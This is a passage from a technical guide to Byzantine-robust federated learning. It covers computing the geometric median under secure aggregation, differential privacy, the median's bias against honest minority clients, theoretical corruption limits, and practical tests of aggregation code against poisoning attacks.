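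The operator still needs an estimate of the corrupted fraction to choose the number of clients per round. If a server expects 25% corruption and samples 67 clients per round, there is a 1% risk that corrupted clients make up at least half the sample in any of 1,000 rounds. If the true fraction is 35%, this happens in about six of those rounds. The operator should base the sample size on the highest fraction that seems plausible. Unlike a high $\hat f$ in a trimmed mean, a larger sample doesn't reduce accuracy, though it requires more communication.

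## Computing the median when the server sees only averages

Updates can leak information about clients' data even though the data stay on the client. Many federated systems therefore use secure averaging, which shows the server only the average of the updates. Most robust rules don't work under this protocol because they have to inspect individual updates. The geometric median does work, but in the basic version the server has to trust clients to compute their own weights.

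### How secure averaging works

A common protocol hides each value behind random masks that cancel in the sum. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, so a masked value looks completely random.

Suppose three clients hold 5, 7 and 9, and the arithmetic wraps around at 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 30, clients 1 and 3 share 81, and clients 2 and 3 share 46. They send 16, 23 and 82. The server adds these and gets 121, which wraps around to 21, the correct sum.

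For a weighted average, client $k$ masks both its weighted update $\beta_k w_k$ and its weight $\beta_k$. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the weights. Pillutla and colleagues give the total communication for $m$ clients and $d$ parameters as order $md + m^2$. With 100 clients and the digit-recognition network, $md$ is about 20 million and $m^2$ is 10,000, so the masks add little communication.

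The masks cancel only in sums, but a trimmed mean has to sort the values, and other rules compare whole updates. Mai, Yan and Pang conclude in *RFLPA* that existing defences against poisoning are incompatible with secure averaging because they analyse readable updates. Cryptographic protocols can compute nonlinear functions of hidden inputs, but their overhead is at least of order $md\log m$, compared with $m\log m$ for an efficient secure average. For the digit network, that is a factor of about 200,000.

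### One secure call per Weiszfeld iteration

No fixed weighted sum of the updates is robust, but RFA changes the weights between calls to the averaging routine. Each Weiszfeld iteration computes one weighted average, so it needs only one call.

1. The server sends its current estimate $z$ to the clients.
2. Each client measures the distance from $z$ to its own update and computes its weight, $\beta_k = \alpha_k/\max(\nu, \lVert z-w_k\rVert)$.
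3. A secure call returns the weighted average, which is the next estimate.

The server never learns any individual client's update, distance or weight. If clients mask their weights as described above, the server does learn the sum of the weights, which is enough to compute the net pull at the estimate it sent out. The stopping test recommended earlier therefore still works.

Three iterations take three uploads and three downloads per client, compared with one of each in FedAvg. For the digit network, with four bytes per parameter, each client uploads 2.4 megabytes per round instead of 0.8. These figures hold if the solver starts from the previous model, which the clients already have. Starting from the average would be less robust and would need a fourth call. The eight iterations suggested for 40% corruption require eight times as much communication as FedAvg.

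Clients train only once per round, so the extra calls add communication but no training. Clients also have to stay connected through all the calls. If honest clients drop out after the first call, the corrupted share is larger in the later ones.

At low corruption, RFA makes no faster progress per round than FedAvg, so the extra calls gain nothing. In later experiments on EMNIST, clients holding a quarter of the total weight trained a linear model on photographic negatives of their images. RFA reached 52.8% accuracy and FedAvg 41.2%, so here the extra calls improved the model.

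The one-step variant of RFA starts from the zero vector and needs only one call. It returns the average direction of the updates multiplied by the harmonic mean of their lengths. This variant reached 51.4% in the same test. When corrupted clients instead reversed the average of a convolutional network, it reached 67.9%, compared with 63.0% for three iterations.

An operator could also use the saved communication to sample more clients. One iteration with 201 clients needs as many uploads as three iterations with 67. By the previous section's figures, if 25% of clients are corrupted, the larger sample lowers the highest corrupted share expected over 1,000 rounds from just under half to under 40%. However, it doesn't remove the error from stopping after one iteration.

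### What the averages can still reveal

A weighted average hides a client only if that client's weight is a small part of the total. Suppose the $m$ clients have equal $\alpha_k$, no two updates are more than $B$ apart, and the solver never divides by less than $\nu$. One client's weight is then at most $1/\nu$ times its $\alpha_k$, while each of the others has at least $1/B$ times the same $\alpha_k$. Its share of the average is therefore at most

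$$\frac{B}{B + (m-1)\nu}.$$

With 100 clients and $\nu = B/10$, the limit is 9%. With $\nu = 10^{-6}B$, it is 99.99%. If an estimate lands within $10^{-6}B$ of one client's update, the next average is nearly a copy of that update. This is another reason to use a smoothing parameter larger than $10^{-6}$.

Smoothing doesn't help when the median equals one client's update, which happens when one hospital holds more than half the weight. The server then receives that hospital's parameters as the result, and no protocol for computing that result can keep them secret.

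### Why clients have to be honest about their weights

In the five-client example, the corrupted client at $(M,0)$ should report a weight of $0.2/M$ when the estimate is at the origin. If it reports 0.2 instead, the secure call returns $(M/5, 0)$, the plain average. The server can't detect this because it sees neither the client's weight nor its update.

More iterations don't solve the problem, because a client can behave correctly until the last call. The result of that call is the sum of what the clients submit, divided by the sum of their reported weights, so one client can move it anywhere, just as it could move an ordinary average. Pillutla and colleagues therefore say that full Byzantine robustness is provably impossible using only averages. RFA is robust to clients that choose any update, provided they compute their weights correctly and keep the same update in every iteration.

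It matters more that corrupted clients compute their weights correctly than that they keep their updates fixed. A client that computes the right weight for whatever update it submits can add a vector of length at most $\alpha_k$ to the numerator, measured from the current estimate. The earlier bound for a solver that starts from the previous model, $\max(D_0,\, r/(1-2\alpha))$, treats each iteration separately, so it still holds if corrupted clients switch updates between calls, although the estimates may never converge.

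Trusted hardware is one way to enforce correct weights. Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area where the device's owner cannot alter a running program. Pillutla and colleagues suggest that combining RFA with enclaves could guarantee Byzantine robustness. The server's operator would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and exclude clients without enclaves.

Cryptographic checks are an alternative. *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* presents single-server secure aggregation protocols and a way to verify that hidden values lie in an allowed range. A full proof that a client computed its distance correctly would be more demanding, but RFA may not need one.

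Suppose each client submits $\beta_k(w_k - z)$ instead of $\beta_k w_k$, and the server adds the average to $z$. An honest client's vector then has length at most $\alpha_k$, and its weight lies between 0 and $\alpha_k/\nu$. If the protocol enforces these two limits, the bound above holds even for clients that lie about everything else, because its proof requires only that their vectors obey the length limit and their weights aren't negative. A dishonest client can still slow the solver by submitting a zero vector with the largest allowed weight, which has the same effect as returning the current estimate.

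The check has to limit the length of the whole vector. If it only limits each coordinate to $\alpha_k$, a client with 199,210 parameters can submit a vector up to 446 times the allowed length.

### Other ways to combine privacy and a median

The table compares the options for 100 clients.

| Arrangement | Vectors each client sends per round | What others see | Must clients compute weights honestly? |
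|---|---|---|---|
| RFA, three iterations | 3 | Three weighted averages | Yes |
| RFA, one iteration | 1 | One weighted average | Yes |
| Secure averages in groups of five | 1 | 20 group averages | No |
| Two servers | 2, one to each server | Distances between updates, and the result | No |
| Over-the-air computation | 1 per iteration, all at the same time | Noisy weighted averages | Yes |
| Peer-to-peer agreement | 99 per exchange | Every client's update | No |

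**Secure averages within groups.** The server can run secure averaging separately in each group and then take the geometric median of the group averages, which it is allowed to see. It can run as many iterations of the median computation as needed without contacting the clients again. A client that sends a false update can corrupt only its own group's average.

The drawback is that larger groups improve privacy but reduce robustness. Groups of ten hide each update among nine others, but the median tolerates only 4 corrupted clients out of 100. Using pairs raises this to 24 but gives little privacy, because a client that tells the server its own update also reveals its partner's.

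Reshuffling the groups each round helps when clients have different data, but it weakens privacy further. If the clients' updates stayed the same from round to round, the server could typically solve for all 100 updates after six rounds of seeing the averages of 20 random groups. Real updates change, which makes this harder, but they may change slowly late in training.

Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, report that earlier methods combining secure aggregation with robust rules work when clients' data are similar but fail when the data differ.

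In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, two servers that don't collude run the robust rule together. Each client can split its update into two random-looking vectors that add up to it, and send one to each server. The method supports distance-based rules, including RFA, but it reveals how similar the clients' updates are.

Distances are enough for the median because every Weiszfeld estimate is a weighted average of the updates. If $z = \sum_k \lambda_k w_k$, where the $\lambda_k$ sum to 1, and $d_{jk}$ is the distance between updates $j$ and $k$, then

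$$\lVert z - w_j\rVert^2 = \sum_k \lambda_k d_{jk}^2 - \frac12 \sum_{k,l} \lambda_k\lambda_l d_{kl}^2.$$

The servers can therefore run all the iterations on a table of distances and combine the updates only once, at the end. To start from the previous model, they add that model to the table as one more point.

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* calls the leaked information marginal for large networks. For 100 clients, it consists of 4,950 distances, compared with 20 million parameters. In a small group of hospitals, however, the distances could show which hospitals have unusual patients. The larger obstacle is finding two organisations that everyone trusts not to collude.

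Over-the-air computation relies on the fact that radio signals sent at the same time on the same frequency add up at the receiver. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this to compute each Weiszfeld iteration. All clients simultaneously transmit $\beta_k w_k$ and a scaled version of $\beta_k$, and the server divides the first sum it receives by the second. An iteration therefore takes the same radio time for 100 clients as for ten.

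The channel weakens and shifts each client's signal, so the client corrects for this before transmitting. A client with poor reception, or one very close to the current estimate, may need more power than it has. It then scales down its whole message, which lowers its weight in the median, as having less data would.

Huang and colleagues start the solver from the previous model. Their scaling multiplies each $\beta_k$ by $\lVert z\rVert/\sqrt d$, so the method fails if the estimate is exactly zero, and clients should send full parameters rather than changes. They also assume that clients know their channels perfectly and that the server's broadcasts arrive without errors. The method is meant for models with at most a few tens of thousands of parameters, which excludes the digit network, and they tested it only in simulation. Privacy comes from the overlap of the signals, not from encryption,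 so a receiver close to one client might pick up mostly that client's signal.

**Peer-to-peer agreement.** Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) remove the server in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*. Each client sends its gradient to all the others and aggregates the gradients it receives. Byzantine clients can cause honest ones to receive different sets of gradients, so the honest clients need several exchanges to agree on nearly the same result. One natural method, in which each client takes the median of the most tightly clustered subset, may never reach agreement.

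In the algorithm of Cambus and colleagues, each client discards the most extreme values in every coordinate, which leaves a box within the range of the honest values. It draws a second box around the geometric medians of all sufficiently large subsets of the updates, moves to the midpoint of the two boxes' intersection, and repeats. The algorithm tolerates up to about a third of the clients being Byzantine, and it provably approximates the honest clients' median within a factor of $2\sqrt d$. For the digit network that factor is about 890, so the guarantee is weak at this scale. In experiments with ten clients, one of them Byzantine, accuracy exceeded 78% in every setting.

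This arrangement is useful when no one trusts a central server, but it doesn't keep updates private. It also requires a lot of communication, since 100 clients send 9,900 vectors in each exchange.

### Adding noise to protect individual clients

Secure averaging hides updates from the server, but the published model can still reveal information about a client. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise, so that replacing one client's data barely changes the probability of any result. The amount of noise depends on the *sensitivity*, which is the farthest such a replacement can move the result.

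Suppose each client shortens its update to length at most $C$. Replacing one of $n$ updates then moves the plain average by at most $2C/n$, but it can move the median by $2C$, however many clients there are. For example, let 50 clients send a vector of length $C$ and another 50 send its negative. Whichever of these two vectors the 101st client sends is the median, so switching from one to the other moves the median by $2C$. The median can't move farther, because it always lies within $C$ of the origin.

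The median is rarely this unstable when honest updates form a single cluster, but differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset. Adding noise with a standard deviation of $2C$ to each of the digit network's parameters produces a noise vector of length about $890C$, far larger than any update. For an average over 10,001 clients, noise with a standard deviation equal to the sensitivity has a length of only $0.09C$.

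*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) finds that nonlinear robust rules often have high sensitivity, and that simply adding noise to them may prevent training from converging. In its method, the server mixes each client's vector with the previous noisy result before applying the robust rule. Because the previous result is already public and the same for all clients, giving it 90% of the weight in the mixture reduces the sensitivity of a geometric median from $2C$ to $0.2C$, but the model then responds more slowly to new updates.

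They prove that this method's error is of the best possible order for strongly convex losses. The error due to privacy shrinks with the square of the number of honest clients, so robustness and privacy are compatible in a large enough population. But the method assumes a trusted server that sees every client's vector, so it can't simply replace the median in a system with secure averaging.

The one-step variant of RFA is more promising for such a system. With equal weights and $\nu \le C$, replacing one client's update changes the numerator by at most $2/n$ and the denominator by at most $(1/\nu - 1/C)/n$. The denominator is never below $1/C$, so the sensitivity is at most

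$$\frac{C}{n}\Big(1 + \frac{C}{\nu}\Big).$$

For $\nu = C/10$ this is $11C/n$, about five times the sensitivity of the average, and it falls as the number of clients grows. With 10,001 clients, noise equal to the sensitivity has a total length of about $0.5C$. For $\nu = 10^{-6}C$, the formula gives a useful limit only with millions of clients.

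## When honest clients hold different data

The geometric median can produce a worse model than the average even when every client is honest. If most updates lie close together and the rest lie off to one side, the median stays near the larger group, while the average moves towards the smaller one. Attackers make this harder to handle because they can hide among honest clients whose data are unusual.

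### The median follows the majority

Suppose 70 of 100 honest clients send the update $A$ and the other 30 send $B$. The average lies 30% of the way from $A$ to $B$. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates, and here it is exactly $A$, however far away $B$ is. Moving a distance $d$ from $A$ adds $70d$ to the total for the clients at $A$ and removes at most $30d$ for the clients at $B$.

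Clients can differ a great deal without causing this gap. If their updates form three equal groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the median and the average are both at its centre. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) object in *SpectralKrum* that when honest updates form several clusters, the median settles on a compromise that may match no client's direction. That is true of the triangle, but in the 70/30 case the median is exactly the larger group's update.

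Random noise narrows the gap. Clients often compute gradients on small batches of examples, which adds an error to each update. In a model with many parameters, these errors point in nearly perpendicular directions. If each error is $\rho$ times as long as the distance from $A$ to $B$, the median lies a fraction $x$ of the way to $B$, where

$$\frac{0.7\,x}{\sqrt{x^2+\rho^2}} = \frac{0.3\,(1-x)}{\sqrt{(1-x)^2+\rho^2}}.$$

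| Noise relative to the gap, $\rho$ | Position of the median | Position of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 26% | 30% |
| 2 | 29% | 30% |

When updates are very noisy, they are all about equally far from the median, so they get about equal weight. The median therefore underweights the minority most when clients compute their updates accurately.

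### Minority clients and rare classes over many rounds

The bias points the same way in every round, so it doesn't average out. Suppose each client's loss is half the squared distance from the model to that client's own best model, which is $a$ for 70 clients and $b$ for the other 30, a distance $D$ away. FedAvg ends up 30% of the way from $a$ to $b$. With the median, every step follows the majority's gradient, and training ends at $a$. The minority's loss is $0.5D^2$, about twice the $0.245D^2$ it has under FedAvg, and the average loss over all clients is 43% higher than under FedAvg.

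At $a$, the majority's gradients are zero and the minority's have length $D$. The geometric median of 70 zero vectors and 30 vectors of length $D$ is zero, so the model stays at $a$ and more rounds don't help the minority.

The model can lose rare classes in the same way. In a standard classifier, a client with no examples of a class always pushes that class's score down, and clients that have the class push it up. If only 30 of 100 clients have it and their updates differ from the rest mainly in this way, the median stays close to the other 70 updates, and the model gradually stops predicting the class. This bias is consistent with the median's loss of accuracy in Karimireddy and colleagues' test with rare digits, and with the small influence of hospitals with distant updates in Malkani's study.

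Sampling more clients makes this worse for the minority. If the server samples ten clients per round, clients from the 30% group form a majority and set the direction in about 5% of rounds. With 100 clients drawn from a large population, this happens in about one round in 100,000. The larger samples that protect against a corrupted majority therefore also nearly eliminate the rounds in which an honest minority sets the direction.

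Some rules remove suspicious clients and average the updates from the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* notes that the remaining clients may hold too few examples of some labels, and that equal weights don't correct for this.

### Unusual and corrupted clients can look identical

Suppose the server again receives 70 updates at $A$ and 30 at $B$, but 30 clients are now corrupted. If the corrupted clients are the 30 at $B$, the honest average is $A$. If they are among the 70 at $A$, the honest clients are 40 at $A$ and 30 at $B$, and their average lies 43% of the way from $A$ to $B$. The server receives the same 100 vectors in both cases, so its output must be off by at least 21% of the distance from $A$ to $B$ in one of them. To guarantee a smaller error, the server would need other information, such as trusted data, rather than a better formula.

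Attackers can also decide which honest group's position the median takes. If they place their updates at or beyond $B$, the median moves from $A$ to $B$, which is still an honest position, once the honest majority at $A$ makes up less than half of all clients. This requires a corrupted share of 28.6% when honest clients are split 70/30, 16.7% when they are split 60/40, and about 2% when they are split 51/49.

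When honest updates are widely spread, an attacker can also submit an update in the empty space between them. Tripathi and colleagues warn that a rule based on distances may wrongly treat such an update as the consensus. They tested Krum, which picks the single update closest to its neighbours, on small photographs with very uneven class shares. Its accuracy averaged 26–28% across attacks, below that of the coordinatewise median. The medoid also picks a single update and carries the same risk.

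### How the guarantee depends on the spread

Write $V$ for the average squared distance of the $n-f$ honest updates from their own average, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are corrupted. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the squared distance from the geometric median to the honest average is at most $\kappa V$, with

$$\kappa = 4\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)^2.$$

The factor of 4 is unnecessary, because squaring the earlier bound from *Weight for Robustness* with equal weights gives $\kappa = \big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)^2$. If the server knows $f$, the earlier lower limit for any rule becomes $f/(n-2f)$.

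| Corrupted share | $\kappa$ for the geometric median | Lowest possible $\kappa$ for any rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.27 | 0.125 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 9 | 2 |

The median's $\kappa$ doesn't approach zero as the fraction of corrupted clients shrinks. If honest clients are evenly split between $-1$ and $+1$, a single corrupted client can break the tie and put the median one standard deviation from the honest average, however many honest clients there are.

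*Fixing by Mixing* extends this to training by assuming that $V \le G^2$ at every model, for some fixed $G$. Clients send gradients computed on all their data. The squared length of the honest gradient at the chosen model is then at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term inversely proportional to the number of rounds. If all clients have the same data, $G=0$ and the bound approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Otherwise, the bound stays above $4\kappa G^2$ however many rounds are run.

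### Why the tolerable share can fall below one half

The assumption of a fixed $G$ fails even for simple problems. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, and two clients have gradients $\theta$ and 0. Then $V = \theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as the model moves away from the optimum. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the spread grow with the length of the honest clients' average gradient $\bar g$:

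$$V \le G^2 + B^2\lVert \bar g\rVert^2.$$

The example satisfies this with $G=0$ and $B=1$. Under this weaker assumption, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

For $B=0$ this is the usual limit of one half. For $B^2=1$ it is a third, and for $B^2=2$ a quarter.

The proof uses $f$ clients whose losses rise steeply around one point, $f$ clients whose losses rise equally steeply around another, and $n-2f$ clients with nearly flat losses. Either steep group could be the corrupted one. The flat clients are honest, but their gradients are too small to show which, so an honest majority isn't enough.

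The limit above also follows from $\kappa$. Far from the optimum, $G^2$ is negligible, and the norm of the aggregate's error can reach $\sqrt\kappa\, B$ times the norm of the gradient. If $\kappa B^2 \ge 1$, the error can cancel the gradient. When $\kappa$ takes its lowest possible value, $f/(n-2f)$, the condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$ becomes that limit.

The geometric median has a larger $\kappa$, so it needs a smaller $B$. With 10% corruption, its guarantee requires $B^2 < 0.79$, whereas the limit for any algorithm is 8. With no corruption, it requires $B^2 < 1$, and the method can fail just above this limit. If 51 honest clients have gradient 0 and 49 have gradient $\theta$, then $B^2 = 1.04$. The geometric median is 0, so the model never moves, however far it is from the optimum.

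Before reaching the limit, corruption already slows training and raises the error. In the theorem of Allouah and colleagues, the rate of convergence is proportional to $1-\kappa B^2$, so $\kappa B^2 = 0.75$ can mean four times as many rounds. They also prove that every algorithm has an error of at least a constant times

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

For $B^2=2$, increasing the corrupted share from 10% to 20% raises this floor sixfold.

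An experiment to test the limit used ten honest clients, each holding a single digit class, and one to nine corrupted clients that sent reversed gradients. Training a linear classifier failed with all four aggregation rules, including the geometric median, once the corrupted share exceeded a quarter. Each rule was applied after nearest-neighbour mixing, so the failure was not simply a weakness of the plain median. The four methods were similar, however, so a different one might have succeeded.

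### Mixing each update with its neighbours

In nearest-neighbour mixing, each average covers $n-\hat f$ updates, where $\hat f$ is the assumed number of corrupted clients. The effect on the minority depends strongly on $\hat f$. In the 70/30 case with $\hat f=10$, the average for each client at $A$ covers all 70 updates there and 20 of those at $B$. The majority's mixed updates therefore lie 22% of the way from $A$ to $B$, and so does the median.

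| Assumed number corrupted, $\hat f$ | Median after mixing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26% of the way to $B$ |
| 10 | 22% |
| 25 | 7% |
| 30 or more | 0% |

Mixing does not help a group of $\hat f$ or fewer clients, because the whole group could be corrupted. An operator who sets $\hat f$ high to be safe therefore also excludes more honest minorities. In their study of misjudged corruption, Chen and colleagues prove a bound for mixing that is proportional to $\hat f$ even when no client is corrupted.

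*Fixing by Mixing* proves that, after mixing, $\kappa$ is at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. This bound goes to zero as the share of corrupted clients does, which the median can't achieve alone. But with the sharper $\kappa$ above, the new bound is smaller than the old one only if less than about 6% of clients are corrupted. At higher shares, only experiments support mixing.

In the most useful of these, researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with 17 clients, 4 of them corrupted. They drew each client's class shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which gives most clients only a few classes; higher values make the clients more alike. The table gives the geometric median's accuracy, in percent, under five attacks.

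| Method | Worst attack | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median alone | 57.9 | 81.3 |
| Random grouping, then median | 39.8 | 74.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then median | 75.3 | 86.9 |

Plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy without attackers, so even mixing left a large loss of accuracy. Mixing wasn't the best choice against every attack, since the median alone reached 92.0% under one that reduced mixing to 81.3%, but an operator can't choose the attack. The results are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, which overstates the performance of all three methods. They varied between the five repetitions by about 10 points for the median's worst case and 3 for mixing's.

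### Random grouping

Random grouping did worst in that table, although pairing clients had restored most of the median's accuracy in the earlier tests by Karimireddy and colleagues. The amount of corruption probably explains the difference. Pairing 17 clients gives nine groups, and four corrupted clients can spoil four of them, or 44%. Grouping gave the best result under three of the five attacks but failed badly under the other two.

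It is also erratic. If the server randomly pairs the clients in the 70/30 case, the median of the pair averages lies halfway to $B$ in 54% of rounds, stays at $A$ in 22%, and is tied between the two in the rest. The minority's influence is therefore about right only when averaged over many rounds.

*Fixing by Mixing* found similar failures with less corruption on CIFAR-10. Only 2 of 17 clients were corrupted, and they shifted their updates slightly, staying within the spread of the honest ones. With a Dirichlet parameter of 1, grouping followed by the geometric median ended near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. With a parameter of 10, where clients are much more alike, it barely reached 30%. Mixing did much better with both parameters.

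The earlier advice to pair clients at random when their data differ is therefore best kept for cases where little corruption is likely. If the server sees individual updates and up to a quarter of clients may be corrupted, the evidence for mixing is stronger.

### Momentum on the clients

With momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_t.$$

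This reduces the noise that attackers can hide in. In the bound from *Fixing by Mixing*, the spread due to small batches shrinks by a factor of $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, which is 1/19 for $\beta=0.9$. The spread due to differences between clients' data, $G^2$, doesn't shrink, because each client's data are the same in every round.

Momentum therefore doesn't correct the median's bias and can increase it, because the median moves closer to the majority when there is less noise (see the first table in this section). All three methods in the digit experiment used $\beta=0.9$, so their results don't show how much momentum helped. Momentum suits hospitals better than phones, because a phone that the server samples only once a month would send an average of very old gradients.

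### Personalised models

If each client keeps part of the model to itself, the shared part no longer has to fit everyone. In the example with best models $a$ and $b$, the shared part could be $a$, and each minority client could learn the difference $b-a$ locally. This is consistent with the earlier result of Pillutla and colleagues, where giving each client a personal part of a linear model nearly closed the gap between the median and plain averaging.

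Of these remedies, only this one can help a minority smaller than the assumed number of corrupted clients. Each client must have enough data to train its personal part of the model and must store that part between rounds. A new client from the minority starts with a shared model that fits the majority.

### Measuring the honest spread before training

Allouah and colleagues estimate $G$ and $B$ by training a model without attackers and choosing a second model extremely far from it. They measure the spread and the average gradient at 101 points on the line between the two. For each of 100 values of $B^2$, they find the smallest $G^2$ that fits all the points, then keep the pair with the lowest error bound. Real training doesn't follow that line, so an operator would do better to measure at models saved during a trial run.

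1. Run FedAvg with trusted clients and save the model at several stages, from the start to the end.
2. At each saved model, have every trial client compute an update on all its data, with the same local steps as in the real system.
3. Compute the average update $\bar g$, its squared length $S = \lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, and the spread $V$.
4. Divide $V$ by $S$ and compare the result with $1/\kappa$ for the highest plausible corrupted share. The limits are 0.79 for 10% corruption, 0.44 for 25% and 0.11 for 40%.
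5. Compute the geometric median of the same updates and measure its distance from $\bar g$.
6. Train once with the median and no attackers, and compare its accuracy with FedAvg's for each client and each class.

The spread equals the average squared length of the updates minus $S$. Each client can therefore include the squared length of its update in the secure average, and the server can compute the spread without access to any individual update.

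If $V/S$ is below the limit, the median is guaranteed to point at least partly in the direction of the honest average. Training may still work above the limit, because the guarantee covers the worst case. If clients' data differ, the ratio always exceeds the limit eventually, since $S$ approaches zero near the best model while $V$ does not. The useful thing to measure is how good the model already is when the ratio first exceeds the limit.

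The fifth and sixth steps show whether the median is biased. A large spread with a small gap between median and average means the updates are roughly symmetric, so grouping or mixing would help little if there are no attackers. A large gap means the median gives some clients too little weight, and the accuracy figures show which ones.

The trial clients have to include unusual ones. If they are all phones belonging to one company's employees, $V$ will be too small and the minority will be missing from the test. The operator should also compare the size of the smallest group whose accuracy matters with the number of corrupted clients the system is meant to tolerate. If the group is smaller, no rule that uses only the updates can protect it reliably, and it needs a personalised model or a separate one.

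## Testing the rule against attacks

Before testing a deployed geometric median against attacks, an operator should check that the code actually computes one. The tests then need to include several kinds of attack, because an attack that ruins an average may barely move a median, and some attacks harm a median more than an average.

### Checking what the code computes

The name given to an aggregation function does not always match the rule being tested. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) compares its blockchain-based training system with a baseline it calls the geometric median. According to the paper's formula, this baseline picks the submitted update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This is the rule from the first section that two colluding clients can defeat, not the geometric median or the medoid.

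Their baseline also lost accuracy without any attack. They spread the CIFAR-10 photographs evenly over 200 clients and used 75 per round. The baseline reached 84% accuracy and FedAvg reached 97%. The baseline returns one client's update, with all of that client's noise, so the 13-point loss is not evidence about the geometric median.

A test with four equally weighted updates catches most such mix-ups: $(2,4)$, $(9,9)$, $(1,1)$ and $(33,-27)$. The diagonals of the quadrilateral they form cross at $(3,3)$. The unit vectors from that point toward opposite corners cancel, so it is the exact geometric median.

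| Output after about 50 iterations | Rule |
|---|---|
| $(3,\,3)$ | Geometric median |
| $(2,\,4)$ | Medoid |
| $(1,\,1)$ | Update with the smallest sum of squared distances |
| $(5.5,\,2.5)$ or $(2,\,1)$ | Coordinatewise median |
| $(11.25,\,-3.25)$ | Average |

The same four updates allow further checks.

- **Weights:** report 100 examples for the client at $(9,9)$ and 10 for each of the others. A weighted median returns $(9,9)$, and an unweighted one still returns $(3,3)$.
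- **Layers:** put the two coordinates in different layers of a model. If the output changes, the library takes a separate median for each layer.
- **Boundedness:** move the fourth update outwards along its diagonal, to $(1{,}003,\,-997)$, then $(1{,}000{,}003,\,-999{,}997)$ and beyond. The exact median stays at $(3,3)$, so any movement is solver error. A solver that starts from the average and stops after three iterations is off by about 1.2% of the distance to the moved update.
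- **Number format:** repeat the test in the format that the real system uses. The largest 16-bit floating-point number is 65,504, so the squared length of an update overflows once the update is longer than about 256.

The operator should then repeat the boundedness check on one saved round of real updates. Real updates lack the symmetry of the example, so the median may move at first but should soon level off.

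### Why some attacks harm a median more than an average

Suppose there are many clients and a quarter of them are corrupted. As in the analysis of grouping, the honest updates differ by independent noise, and all lie at distance $R$ from their average in nearly perpendicular directions. The table shows how far different corrupted updates move the average and the exact geometric median.

| Corrupted updates | Average moves | Median moves |
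|---|---|---|
| Identical, $100R$ away | $25R$ | $0.35R$ |
| Identical, $R$ away | $0.25R$ | $0.35R$ |
| Identical, $0.3R$ away | $0.075R$ | $0.30R$ |
| Shifted by $0.3R$, each with its own noise | $0.075R$ | $0.074R$ |

The median keeps the effect of the first attack small, but it does worse than the average against the next two. Corrupted clients that send identical nearby updates all pull the median in the same direction at full strength, while most of each honest client's pull is in the direction of its own noise.

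If a share $\alpha$ of clients is corrupted and all of them send the same update, they move the median farther than the average whenever that update is within $R/\sqrt{1-2\alpha}$ of the honest mean. This distance is $1.4R$ for 25% corruption and $2.2R$ for 40%. An attacker can therefore do more damage to a median than to an average with updates no more unusual than honest ones.

The last row describes clients that actually train, but on bad data. Their updates have their own noise, so the median moves about as far as the average. This explains why a median often helps little against wrong labels.

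### Large outliers and unfinished solvers

If a large outlier ruins training despite the median, the solver is the first thing to check.

A 2024 comparison by Benjamin and colleagues is older than the other results in this section, but it includes both FedAvg and a run without attackers. It also tests the solver, though not by design. One of its rules minimises the Huber loss using exactly the smoothed Weiszfeld iteration, with equal weights and $\nu = 0.2$. This rule runs for up to 100 iterations, while RFA runs for three.

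The comparison has three tasks, each with two corrupted clients. Five clients trained a ResNet18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, with data that differed moderately between clients. Seven clients from different regions fine-tuned a pre-trained network on satellite images, and six hospitals fine-tuned another on skin images. The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and account for differences in class size.

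| Task and rule | No attack | Scaled tenfold | Small shift | Reversed | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 iterations | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 100 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Satellite, FedAvg | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Satellite, 3 iterations | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
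| Satellite, up to 100 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Skin, FedAvg | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Skin, 3 iterations | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Skin, up to 100 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

When corrupted clients sent ten times the average honest gradient, the median's score collapsed on the satellite and skin images if it ran for only three iterations. With more iterations, it scored almost as well as without an attack. The two versions scored about the same as each other when there were no attackers and under the small shift. Stopping the solver before it converges would produce this pattern, since stopping early matters most when some updates are far from the others.

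The two versions may also differ in their smoothing and starting point, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of iterations caused the difference in results. Still, it shows that a benchmark result for "RFA" can be far worse than the geometric median can achieve.

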